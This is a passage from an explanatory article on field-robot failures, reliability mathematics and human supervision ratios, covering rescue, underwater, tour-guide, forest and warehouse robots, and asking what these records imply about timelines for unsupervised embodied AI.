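# What field robotics failures reveal about the timeline for embodied AI autonomy

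## What is a field robot, and what counts as a failure of autonomy?

A field robot works in surroundings that nobody has arranged for it, such as a disaster site, the seabed, a street or a home. *Field Robots* (Thorpe and Durrant-Whyte, 2001) describes these robots as machines that work in unstructured environments, with examples from mines, forests, farms, the air and the sea. In an unstructured environment, the layout, objects, light, ground or people vary in ways the robot's designers did not fix in advance. According to IEEE's overview *Field robots*, the discipline grew out of planetary rovers, autonomous land vehicles and the automation of mining and farming in the late 1980s and 1990s. Most traditional field robots work outdoors, but an unfamiliar kitchen is unstructured in the same sense.

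As the opposite case, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Engineers have fixed where the frame stops and how the arm approaches it, and a cage keeps people out. If every frame arrives in the same place, the arm can do its job without sensing the frame. In a collapsed building, the ground shifts, dust coats the lenses and the radio link drops out. On a street, other people and vehicles keep moving while the robot decides what to do. A kitchen is easier, with a flat floor and tolerable light, but the cup could be in any cupboard, behind a wine glass, or half full of cold tea. In the factory, the cage provides much of the safeguarding. Robots in the field must safeguard themselves while they do non-repetitive tasks, according to Carnegie Mellon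 Robotics Institute's *Field Robotics*.

### From sensing to contact

Engineers commonly describe a robot's work as a sequence of sensing, state estimation, planning, control and contact with the world, which the robot performs repeatedly. Some recent software merges several of these stages into one trained network, but the stages still help describe where a failure occurred. Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup from a kitchen it has never entered.

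Sensors supply raw measurements of the robot's surroundings (camera images, distances, touch) and of its own body (joint angles, acceleration). If sunlight from a window washes out the camera image, a white cup can disappear in the glare. Someone watching would see the robot scan the counter and report that there is no cup.

State estimation turns those measurements into a working picture of where the robot is, where the cup is and whether the gripper is holding it. If the estimate is two centimetres off, the fingers close on air and the robot looks clumsy. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it grasps a glass. A robot can also be wrong about whether something has already happened, which looks stranger. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a large evaluation of OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra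 as a robot controller, describes a simulated task of hanging mugs on pegs. In the head camera's image, a mug's handle overlapped the peg, and the model took this as evidence that the mug was hanging, but the mug ended up on the table.

Planning sets the order of the steps and the path of the arm. When planning fails, the robot moves smoothly but does the wrong thing. For example, it reaches for the cup before opening the cupboard, or brings the drink but leaves the refrigerator open. The GPT-6 Astra evaluation also found the refrigerator error. Control converts the planned path into motor commands and corrects small deviations. Bad control makes the arm jerk, overshoot, or arrive after somebody has moved the cup.

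Once a robot touches an object, the result depends on friction, weight and how much the material gives. A cup that is wet, or heavier than it looked because it has tea in it, can slide out of the robot's fingers even if every earlier step worked as designed.

A smashed cup could therefore result from a failure at any of these links. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018), a review of 52 studies, cites research suggesting that even trained roboticists often cannot tell the cause of a failure from its symptoms. Some recent tests are designed to identify where a failure began. For example, *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of 1,156 robot tasks, labels the stage at which failed attempts went wrong.

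Two newer kinds of software span several stages of the chain. One is the robot-trained model, a large pretrained model that developers train further on records of robot or human movement so that it outputs robot actions. Most robot-trained models are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction.

A language-model agent is a general-purpose language model that controls a robot through a software interface, the set-up described in *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026). Such an agent can issue motion commands itself, write code that issues them, or train a separate controller.

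### Autonomy, and the people around the robot

ISO's standard vocabulary for robotics (2021) defines autonomy as a matter of degree: the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, "without human intervention". The welding arm has little autonomy, however reliable it is, because it follows a script. Rivière and Denain exclude such arms and remote-controlled machines from their survey of autonomous robots.

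Teleoperation is direct control of a robot by a person at a distance, as in bomb disposal. The 2021 edition of the standard lists a teleoperated manipulator as a "robotic device", which it does not count as a robot. The draft revision, ISO (2025), keeps that entry but defines teleoperation as the real-time control of a *robot's* motion. The draft also describes a semi-autonomous mode, in which a program and a person steer at the same time and either can override the other. Many field robots fall between teleoperation and full autonomy. IEEE's overview calls the usual arrangement supervised autonomy, in which the robot handles reflexes and local planning and remote operators step in at the task level.

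Intervention is a broader term than teleoperation and covers any human act that the robot needs in order to keep working, from remote advice to picking it up off the floor. A remote worker who clicks on the right cup in a photograph has intervened without steering the robot. Supervision is broader still. When the GPT-6 Astra evaluation moved to real robots, an operator held an emergency stop throughout, and a person judged success from the physical result rather than from the model's output. If the operator never presses the button, the count of interventions does not rise, but the robot is still supervised.

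Any claim of autonomy also applies only within a robot's operating domain, the set of places, weather, speeds and tasks it is approved for. ISO's nearest term, "normal operating conditions", covers factors such as temperature, humidity and the stability of the power supply. That may be enough for a machine in a controlled indoor space, but for the cup robot the list would have to include toddlers, glass-fronted cupboards and wet floors.

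A robot generalises when it succeeds with places, objects or tasks that were not in its training data. Without this ability, developers would have to retrain it for each new home. Rivière and Denain call it "transfer" and advise readers not to assume it unless a demonstration shows it. In one of their examples, a robot unlocking a door turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that its developers had trained it on that lock.

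### Fault, failure and harm

Everyday speech uses "failure" for a broken part, an unfinished job and an accident alike. Most engineers separate them using the vocabulary from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004). A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot* gives an example. The fault was an overexposed camera image, the error was that the software did not detect a white glue bottle, and the failure was that the bottle never appeared in the robot's record of the objects in front of it.

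Sunlight could itself be called a fault, since Avižienis and colleagues allow for external faults. But an external fault can cause an error only where the system already contains an internal one, which they call a vulnerability. In the kitchen, the vulnerability is a camera that cannot cope with glare. That is the part an engineer can fix, so it makes sense to keep the word "fault" for causes inside the system. Faults can also lie dormant, as when a worn grip pad causes no error until the robot first handles a wet cup.

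Harm is injury or damage to people, property or the surroundings, and it can occur separately from failure. A robot that freezes in the kitchen while fetching a cup has failed but caused no harm. A robot that delivers the cup but knocks a pan of hot oil off the stove has completed its task and may have burned someone. Honig and Oron-Gilad report an older scale that relates the two. On this scale, a failure is benign if the resulting loss is about equal to the value of the service, and catastrophic if the loss is at least ten times that value. Fetching a cup is worth very little, so almost any injury in the kitchen would count as catastrophic.

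The failure rate also depends on how much has to go wrong before something counts as a failure. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz studied reports from 445 dives of Sentry, an autonomous underwater vehicle that surveys the deep sea. They counted any departure from the plan as a "failure event", but only a dive that did not meet its main objectives as a "mission failure". On one dive, drag from a badly placed methane sensor made the vehicle wander off its survey lines at higher speeds, though it still covered every planned depth. Under the broad definition, 43% of dives had a failure, compared with about 5% under the narrow one. Language models did most of the sorting from operators' written accounts, and the researchers settled the cases where the models' results differed. The 43% therefore depends partly on what operators chose to record, but the eightfold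 gap is far too large to be explained by sorting errors.

The older figures also depend on what counts as a failure. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) pooled 13 studies of ground robots in search and rescue and military work. The mean time between failures (operating hours divided by the number of failures) ranged from 6 to 20 hours, depending on the criteria used.

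### What a robot can undo

A failure is recoverable if the robot can still reach the goal afterward, and irreversible if it can't. A robot whose fingers miss an object can usually open them and try again. In one simulated pouring task in the GPT-6 Astra evaluation, however, the cup tipped over early and the liquid ran across the table. The model set the cup upright and kept pouring, but it could not undo the spill, and the attempt failed with most of its allotted steps unused.

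The severity of a failure depends largely on whether someone nearby can help. Honig and Oron-Gilad describe a class of "socially recoverable" errors, in which the robot can continue its plan once another agent helps. In a different simulated task, a peg slipped from the gripper and fell out of reach on the floor, and the model parked the robot's arms. A graduate student in a laboratory could have quickly handed the peg back, but in an empty house the same failure would end the task.

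### One robot, several scores

Suppose the cup robot makes 100 trips. It brings the cup on the first attempt 60 times and after retrying on its own another 20 times. On 12 trips it succeeds only after a remote worker points out the right cup, and on 5 only after someone in the kitchen stands a fallen cup upright. On the other 3, it breaks the cup.

| What the tester accepts as success | Cups fetched in 100 trips |
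|---|---|
| First attempt only | 60 |
| The robot's own retries as well | 80 |
| Remote advice as well | 92 |
| Staff who reset the scene as well | 97 |

All four scores are accurate, and a press release could use any of them, but only the first two describe a robot that worked without help.

Published results vary in this way. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey of the field, reports a trial in which a language-model agent working with a robot-trained model completed 4 of 33 poker hands, or 12%. Only one of those hands, or 3% of the total, was completed without a retry or a request for human help. Extra attempts can also raise a score sharply. When the GPT-6 Astra evaluation allowed ten times the standard number of steps on one simulated benchmark, the success rate roughly tripled. Safety, mechanical limits and time made it hard to raise success rates this way in its real-robot trials.

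A simulation can also give a model extra time to compute. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a team at the robotics company Galbot had the model control 30 seconds of simulated locomotion. This took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours of computing. The simulated physics was paused during every call, whereas a real robot in mid-stride would have fallen over. *Embodied First Exam* sets stricter conditions. In its standard setting, the agent gets only sensor readings and by default cannot reset the scene. GPT-6 Astra did best of the eight agents, succeeding on 34% of the core tasks.

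Commercial robots need the same scrutiny. Rivière and Denain describe Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stows warehouse goods and calls for a person in the rare cases it cannot handle. The box-unloading robot Stretch works by itself once an employee has brought it to the right spot. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for more than six months, but that many unusual situations required teleoperation. DYNA Robotics ran a robot for 24 hours without interventions, and it folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate. This is strong evidence of autonomy within an operating domain limited to folding napkins.

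### The inference under test

Field robots have been breaking down, getting stuck and waiting for rescue for decades. This history is evidence that unsupervised robots are still a long way off only to the extent that the old causes of failure persist. Figures from 2004 may be a poor guide to a robot running a 2026 model if most failures came from software that could not recognise a cup in bad light, but they remain more relevant if the causes were worn joints, lost radio links and wet ceramic, which better software will do less to fix. Records of past failures can show what failed and how much human help kept the robots going, but we cannot predict a date for unsupervised operation from them alone. They also leave out accidents that were prevented by someone standing ready to press the stop button, which an unsupervised robot would have to avoid by itself.

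## How reliable must a robot be to work without supervision?

A robot can work without supervision once its failures are so rare or so minor that nobody has to stand by to fix them. The success rate this requires depends on the task: 99% could be more than enough for folding towels and far too low for driving a car. Even for towels, whether 99% is enough depends on how much work it is measured over and how long a person takes to fix each failure.

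### From one step to a whole task

Fetching a cup can easily take 50 small steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and one failure ruins the task, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), and a 69-step task succeeds just under half the time. For a 50-step task to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.98% of the time.

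Retrying failed steps can make a robot much more reliable. If the robot notices every failed step and can try it once more with the same 99% chance of success, both attempts fail only once in 10,000 times, and the 50-step task succeeds 99.5% of the time. But if one failure in five is irreversible, such as a smashed cup rather than a missed grasp, the success rate falls to 90%. Unlimited retries would add less than half a percentage point, because the robot has only a 90% chance of getting through 50 steps without an irreversible error.

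The robot also has to notice when it has failed, and software agents often don't. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of these agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample excludes runs in which agents caught their mistakes and went on to succeed, so it doesn't show how often agents recover overall.

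The formula pⁿ also assumes that failures are independent. A robot might instead perform every step perfectly in 99 kitchens out of 100 and fail at every step in the last one, where the light is bad. Its average success rate per step is still 99%, but it completes the 50-step task 99% of the time, rather than the 61% given by the formula, and retrying doesn't help in the badly lit kitchen.

Errors can also make later errors more likely. Skills that a robot has reliably learned often fail when chained together, because one skill can leave things in a state that the next cannot handle, according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026). For example, a robot that picks up a cup by the rim may be unable to set it down on a crowded shelf. In simulated tests described in NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment*, no robot-control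 model got through more than four complex subtasks. Software agents showed a similar decline in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), with average accuracy per step falling from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third.

Researchers disagree about whether the risk of failure usually rises, falls or stays constant during a task, and most of the data come from software. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task fitted one set of research-engineering tasks well. Under that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% only on tasks that take a human less than a minute.

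Ord has since concluded that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual curve of success against task length cannot show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same curve. In Zhao's experiments, two language models did worse on the same opening steps when the task was twice as long, partly because the longer task came with longer lists to read. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". pⁿ is best treated as a first estimate for robots too.

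### From a task to a shift

For a robot that works continuously, hours are a more natural unit than steps. If failures occur at a constant average rate, the chance of running for t hours without one is exp(−t/MTBF), where MTBF is the mean time between failures. The formula is given in *Exponential*, part of the engineering handbook published by NIST, the US standards institute. A robot with an MTBF of eight hours has only a 37% chance of finishing an eight-hour shift without a failure, and half of such robots would fail within about five and a half hours. At the MTBFs of 6 to 20 hours that Carlson reported in 2004, robots would complete between 26% and 67% of eight-hour shifts without a failure. To complete 99% of them, a robot would need an MTBF of about 800 hours.

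The constant failure rate is an assumption here too. Engineers describe the failure rate over a machine's life as a bathtub curve, high at first because of manufacturing defects, low in the middle, and high again as parts wear out. *Hardware Data Analysis* (Fries) notes that the exponential formula applies to the middle period. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu, 2005) extended the method so that the failure rate depends on where and how the robot operates. An MTBF measured on a dry floor may be a poor guide to how often the robot will fail in a muddy field.

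A breakdown also matters more when the repair takes longer. Availability, the share of time a robot is fit to work, equals mean time between failures (MTBF) divided by the sum of MTBF and mean repair time. With an eight-hour MTBF and a two-hour repair, availability is 80%. *Mission Reliability Estimation for Repairable Robot Teams* (2005) cites earlier work in which field robots were unavailable about half the time, so repairs took about as long as the work between them.

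A robot can have high availability and still need close supervision. A robot that fails every eight hours and needs a five-minute reset is available about 99% of the time, as is one that fails every 800 hours and spends about eight hours in the workshop. The first needs somebody nearby on every shift, while the second could run for weeks by itself.

### How many robots can one person look after?

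The essay *Fifty Failures a Day*, by jax, describes a warehouse that runs a robot 1,000 times a day. At a 95% success rate, the robot fails 50 times a day, and each time a person has to walk over and fix the problem. If each fix takes five minutes, that adds up to 4 hours and 10 minutes of work a day. At 99.9%, the robot fails once a day, and the work takes five minutes.

How much labour the robot saves depends on how quickly a person could do the job. If folding a towel by hand takes 30 seconds, 1,000 towels take 8 hours and 20 minutes, so the 95% robot saves half the work. At 90% it saves none, because the rescues take as long as the folding. Even at 95%, the calls for help are scattered through the day, so somebody has to stay within reach.

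One person can spread this burden across several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can run "fan-out". Each robot works alone for a while (its neglect time) and then needs attention for a while (the interaction effort, measured here in minutes). It therefore takes up a share of the person's time equal to interaction effort/(neglect time + interaction effort). The fan-out is the inverse of that share:

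robots per person = (neglect time + interaction effort)/interaction effort

Suppose the warehouse robot does its 1,000 tasks in 20 hours of running time, or one every 72 seconds. At 95% reliability, it fails on average once every 20 tasks, so it runs for 24 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of help. One person can look after 29/5, or just under six, robots. At 99.9%, it runs for an average of 20 hours between failures, and one person can look after 241.

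These figures assume that the robots fail one at a time, just as the person becomes free, but real requests bunch up. Suppose requests arrive at random and repair times vary around an average of five minutes. In a standard queueing model, a robot then waits an average of 5 minutes for help if the person is busy half the time, and 45 minutes if the person is busy 90% of the time. A 45-minute wait may be acceptable for a stalled towel folder but not for a vehicle blocking a junction. A shared cause, such as a network outage, can also stop the whole fleet at once.

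Two studies reached different conclusions about whether the fan-out formula overestimates how many robots one operator can supervise. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* used mathematical analysis and simulation, and found maximum team sizes equal to or larger than the fan-out estimate. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual formulas overestimate. Its model includes how long the operator *thinks* a robot can be left alone, and the robot's real ability sets only an upper limit. The second result seems the safer guide for workforce planning, because a nervous operator checks on robots that are doing fine, which uses up time the formula counts as free.

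The best-known commercial ratio comes from driverless taxis. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If the whole fleet were out at once, the assistants could give each car at most 84 seconds of attention an hour. They answer requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously. Waymo's post does not give the number of requests. Senator Markey's office asked Waymo and six other operators for that figure in February 2026. By the end of March, the senator was accusing the industry of "a stunning lack of transparency", according to Axios's *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

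### How many trials does proof take?

A robot may be reliable enough long before anyone can show that it is. If it completes n trials without a failure, the highest failure rate p still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce that record only 5% of the time. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, writes this as (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

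A robot that succeeds in all 20 trials, a respectable number for a demonstration, could still have a failure rate of up to 14% (at 95% confidence). Showing 99.9% reliability at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure.

Measuring a robot's success rate precisely takes many trials. NVIDIA calculates that a 90% success rate over 70 trials gives a 95% confidence interval from 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 trials, the interval narrows to between 88.0% and 91.8%. Many comparisons between robot models rest on differences too small for 70 trials to detect.

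The trials must also resemble the work the robot will do. Fetching three thousand cups in one kitchen is good evidence of a robot's reliability there, but very little evidence of its reliability in a different kitchen. A major software update raises a similar problem, because the earlier trials tested the old software.

Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND worked out the classic case in 2016. Americans were then dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe:

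| What the test must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The true rate to within 20%, if it is about the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below human drivers' (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

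The figure of 275 million miles also comes from the rule of three, by dividing 3 by the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before selling the cars.

Fleets have since grown enough to change part of that conclusion. In February 2026, Waymo reported driving four million miles a week. At that rate, 275 million miles would take about 16 months and the 161 million for injuries about nine months, but the 11 billion for deaths would still take more than 50 years. These comparisons also need a human benchmark for the same roads, whereas Kalra and Paddock used the average for all US driving.

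One objection is that the calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by one of the researchers who later reworked the problem, says that anyone developing such a vehicle would take precautions that already give some confidence in it, and that safe miles then add to that confidence. But the post also says that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that the result depends heavily on the initial level of confidence.

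### The price of an error

How much reliability is enough depends on what an error costs. Suppose an owner accepts $10 a day in losses from a robot that does 1,000 tasks a day. With invented but plausible prices, the requirements differ enormously:

| Error | Cost of one error | Errors the budget allows | Share of tasks that must avoid it | Clean trials needed as proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped towel | $0.20 | 50 a day | 95% | 60 |
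| Broken glass | $10 | 1 a day | 99.9% | 3,000 |
| Injured person | $100,000 | 1 in 27 years | 99.99999% | 30 million |

A single robot would need 82 years to complete the last set of trials. We can therefore learn almost nothing about injuries from an overall success rate, and designers have to limit the harm in other ways, such as making the arm light and slow or having the robot stop and call for help when it is unsure. This lowers the success rate but makes the failures less serious.

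The reliability a robot needs also depends on how many tasks it does and whether a person is present. Rivière and Denain set the bar for warehouse picking at over 99%, but they think a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability could open a large consumer market. At 90%, a robot that folds ten garments a day would get about one wrong, and the household robot could sell at that level because its owner is there to refold it. Cooking is less forgiving because a robot cannot undo overcooking.

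Going from 95% to 99.9% means eliminating 98% of failures, and how hard that is depends on how many causes they have. If glare on the camera accounts for half of them, a lens hood might halve the failure rate in an afternoon. After the common causes are gone, engineers face a long list of rare ones. They also have fewer failures to learn from, since the warehouse robot now fails once a day instead of 50 times. In the power-law or Duane model, a standard one included in NIST's handbook, the failure rate falls as a fixed power of accumulated running time. If that power is one half, every tenfold cut in the failure rate takes a hundredfold increase in running time.

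A fleet of 1,000 robots accumulates as many operating hours in one day as a single robot would in almost three years. Progress in the underlying models can also help. Ord calculated that if the length of task AI agents could manage kept doubling every seven months, each extra "nine" of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, for instance) would take about two more years. But better software does not make a gearbox last longer, and Ord's estimate is based on software tasks and assumes a constant risk of failure.

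Letting hardware fail and replacing it is sometimes cheaper than making it highly reliable. Stancliff and colleagues observed that NASA's planetary rovers achieve very high reliability at very high cost. In a 2006 paper, they calculated that a mission could cost significantly less with cheaper, less reliable components and a supply of spares. This saves money for an unsupervised robot only if it, or another robot, can fit the spares.

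## What breaks most often when robots work in the field?

Motors, tracks and flooded sensors cause the most trouble in some fleets' records, while software crashes do in others. Robots that cross rough ground or move among people also get stuck when nothing is broken. Which problem is most common depends on the machine, how long its developers have been fixing it, and what they count as a failure.

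### Robots in rubble and on army test grounds

Carlson and Murphy (2003), in *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, used manufacturers' reliability measures to assess 13 robots of seven models over two years. The robots averaged 8 hours between failures and were available less than half the time. Among the field robots, the platform caused 42% of failures and the control system (roughly, the onboard computer, its software and the operator's controls) caused 29%.

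A year later, *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004), which covered 15 robots and three years of records, ranked the control system as the most common source of failure, at 32%, and moved the mechanical platform to second. It also used a new classification scheme that included human error, so relabelling may explain some of the change. The mean time between failures had risen to 24 hours, but robots were still available only 54% of the time. These figures imply that each failure put a robot out of service for about 20 hours on average. Carlson and colleagues warned that repair times and the gaps between failures varied too widely for such averages to predict future failures.

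*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) compared ten studies covering 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle (UGV). One study came from the rescue response at the World Trade Center, one from two years of regular use of 13 robots, and eight from field tests at Fort Leonard Wood, a US Army base. As in Carlson's 2004 thesis, the mean time between failures was 6 to 20 hours, and one study recorded 35 failures in 32 days. Effectors, the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings, caused 50% of failures in one study, and the control system caused 54% in another.

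Differences between the robots and their jobs probably explain much of this disagreement. Rubble can damage tracks, while a robot far from its operator is more likely to lose its radio link. Carlson and Murphy list unstable control systems, platforms built for a narrow range of conditions, short radio range and too little bandwidth for video as common causes of failure. Small samples matter too. If one bad connector failed ten times in a study of 35 failures, it would account for 29% of them, and replacing it could change the ranking.

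The taxonomy behind these shares first sorts failures by source. As Honig and Oron-Gilad describe it, physical failures occur in the effectors, sensors, control system, power supply or communications. Human failures come from a designer or a user, and a user can make a mistake (doing the wrong thing) or a slip (attempting the right thing but pressing the wrong button). A physical failure is terminal if it ends the mission, and field-repairable if the crew can fix it with the tools they brought. A track that comes off in rubble is an effector failure, and it is field-repairable if someone can refit the track on the spot.

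Carlson's thesis also reports that slips outnumbered mistakes, but its summary gives no overall share for human error. In two of the source studies, crews could repair two-thirds of the failures on site. In another, 94% of failures stopped the robot's task until the repair was complete.

Honig and Oron-Gilad point out that this taxonomy omits uncertainty caused by the environment and by other people or robots, as well as memory lapses and deliberate misuse. Getting stuck in mud would therefore have to count as an effector failure, or as a design failure by whoever chose the robot's wheels.

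### What goes wrong on a deep-sea dive

The Sentry underwater vehicle has a much longer record. Thierauf and Scheutz analysed 445 of its dives, which covered about 5,400 hours and more than 12,000 kilometres. Something failed on 192 of the dives, but the vehicle had to abort only 24 of those, or about one dive for every 225 hours of operation.

Thierauf and Scheutz describe each failure by its cause, condition and effect. The cause is hardware, software, the environment or a human. The condition is the state of the robot or its surroundings connected with the failure, and whether that state came before, during or after it. The effect is "abortive" if the mission ends, "deviative" if the robot departs from its planned behaviour, and "degradative" if the robot's condition worsens but its behaviour doesn't visibly change.

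The dive with the badly placed methane sensor is an example. The sensor hung from the vehicle's recovery gear, and its drag (a hardware cause) made the vehicle wander off course (a deviative effect) at speeds above 0.6 metres per second (the condition). The crew therefore planned to keep later surveys at or below that speed.

However, somebody had chosen to mount the sensor there, so another analyst could reasonably call the cause human error. Such judgements are hard to make from written reports. The two language models that did the initial sorting agreed fully on only 264 of 387 classifications (68%). The condition under which a failure occurs can also be misleading. A sensor that always cuts out in mid-dive may seem to be failing under water pressure when somebody has set it to switch off after a fixed time.

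Hardware was the most common cause of failures on Sentry, but it did not cause a majority of them. The paper gives no percentages for the four causes. In one software failure, duplicate processes kept sensor data from reaching the navigation system. Human errors included planners sometimes entering survey points that did not match the places the scientists wanted to study. More than a fifth of the faults were constant rather than intermittent, and these tended to be the serious ones, such as a dead actuator or the total loss of a sensor.

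Sentry's high completion rate also depends on the ship's crew, who can fix problems when the vehicle returns from each dive, typically after 12 to 24 hours. A robot left on the seabed for a month would have to handle the same faults without help.

### Software crashes and helpful visitors

Hardware caused a much smaller share of failures in a fleet of 11 tour-guide robots at Expo.02, the Swiss national exhibition of 2002. In *Designing a Secure and Robust Mobile Interacting Robot for the Long Term*, Tomatis, Terrien and colleagues recorded 4,086 critical failures, which stopped a robot until a person intervened, in 13,313 hours of operation. The computer that ran the speech, facial expressions and tour script caused 79% of them, the navigation computer 17%, and hardware 4%.

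Many of the failures came from software that the team was still testing when the exhibition opened. Robots averaged 1.41 hours between critical failures during the first three weeks and 4.61 hours afterwards. Even then, ten robots needed about 25 interventions a day. Most were easy, typically a double-click to restart a program.

The navigation software itself was fairly dependable. In 504 of the navigation computer's 694 critical failures, the robot lost track of its position, mainly because visitors or untrained staff had pushed it without disconnecting its motors. Pushing it this way corrupted its estimate of how far it had moved. Excluding these 504 failures, the software failed about once every 70 hours.

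A later project shows that after developers fix bugs in their own software, most failures can come from software and hardware made elsewhere. Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2016), in *The STRANDS Project*, ran mobile robots in offices and in a home for elderly people for a combined 104 days. In 2014, crashes and deadlocks in the project's software caused most system failures, and the longest run lasted seven days. The team made the software more robust, and in 2015 one robot ran for 28 days. Of that year's seven runs, two ended because of the team's own bugs, one because a decorator switched the robot off, and four because of software or hardware from elsewhere. The usual causes of failure that year included USB drivers, power cables and networks.

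Surveys of developers are less consistent. Wienke and Wrede (2017), in *Results of the Survey Failures in Robotics and Intelligent Systems*, asked developers how often different kinds of fault made their systems fail. The 61 who completed the survey, mostly university researchers, ranked hardware as the most frequent cause, followed by problems such as configuration, coordination and deployment. This contradicted an earlier study by Steinbauer of teams at RoboCup, an international robot competition, which sorted faults into hardware, software, algorithms and interaction with the surroundings. Wienke and Wrede suggest that their results may differ because their survey covered a wider range of robots.

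Of the 21 replies to the survey's question about a typical bug, 10 described basic programming errors, such as memory leaks. Developers may notice these errors immediately and consider them ordinary development work rather than system failures. Wienke and Wrede left the environment off their list of causes because it is not a defect in the robot, but respondents added it eight times. These answers are all opinions and memories rather than counts.

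### Newer robots, shorter records

Recent failure counts come mostly from researchers. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) covers 16 missions in which four-legged ANYmal robots surveyed forests in Finland, Britain and Switzerland. A safety operator with a remote control followed each robot and intervened 67 times in 2.8 hours, or about once every two and a half minutes. Most interventions lasted less than 20 seconds, so the robots operated autonomously about 90% of the time.

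The operator usually stepped in because the robot's local planner could not find a path or was trying alternative routes without making progress. In Finland, a robot sank up to its body in a bog, and the team ended the mission. According to the researchers, laser scanners and cameras could not have detected some of the bog holes and dense undergrowth in advance.

A robot can also need little manual control because it is inactive for much of the mission. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes a field test of a robot team for lunar missions in which unplanned manual control took up 8.45% of mission time. However, one of the robots, a four-legged Spot, was inactive for 31.8% of the mission because of technical problems at the start.

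The largest recent count of robot faults comes from a training run with operators present, rather than from field work. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots practised packing phones for a day and had 30 faults in 660 robot-hours. Nineteen faults began with a computing or network problem, such as a computer running out of memory, and nine with a hardware problem. In the other two, a robot was not ready to start.

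This amounts to one fault every 22 robot-hours, close to the 24 hours that Carlson and colleagues reported in 2004. But a fault in the phone-packing run caused an average of 17 minutes of downtime, compared with about 20 hours in the older records. Packing phones indoors is much easier on robots than searching rubble, staff were on hand, and the control software restarted failed processes automatically. Faults were common, but fast recovery kept downtime to 1.3% of operating time.

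Commercial operators publish less. For inspection robots at oil, gas and power sites, *Stop to Decide* (2026) cites case studies by the manufacturers ANYbotics and Boston Dynamics, which have little reason to advertise breakdowns. *Harness Robotic OS* (2026) reports trials in which a four-legged patrol robot reached every waypoint, but leaves longer trials to future work. Trials like these show that the robot can do the job, but not what will make it fail after months of use.

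*CostNav* (2025) cites one delivery robot operator's estimate that its machines could navigate more than 80% of their environment autonomously. Remote staff helped with problems such as road crossings and blocked paths, and an employee went out if a robot was damaged or had too little battery to get home. The statement does not break down these interventions by cause. Comparable figures for farm robots and current military ground robots are hard to find.

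Customer reviews provide some of the missing evidence on household robots. *Using Online Customer Reviews to Classify, Predict, and Learn about Domestic Robot Failures* sorted 10,072 Amazon reviews by which of twelve types of failure they described. Such reviews can show which failures annoy owners, but they can't give a failure rate because nobody knows how many hours the robots ran.

### Which failures could better decisions prevent?

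Better decision-making would help with some of these causes much more than others:

| Cause | Examples | What better decisions could do |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choices | Picking an unreachable waypoint; repeating a route that gets nowhere | Remove the cause |
| Difficult surroundings and people | Bogs, undergrowth, ocean currents, visitors who push the robot | Avoid some trouble, recover from some, and call for help with the rest |
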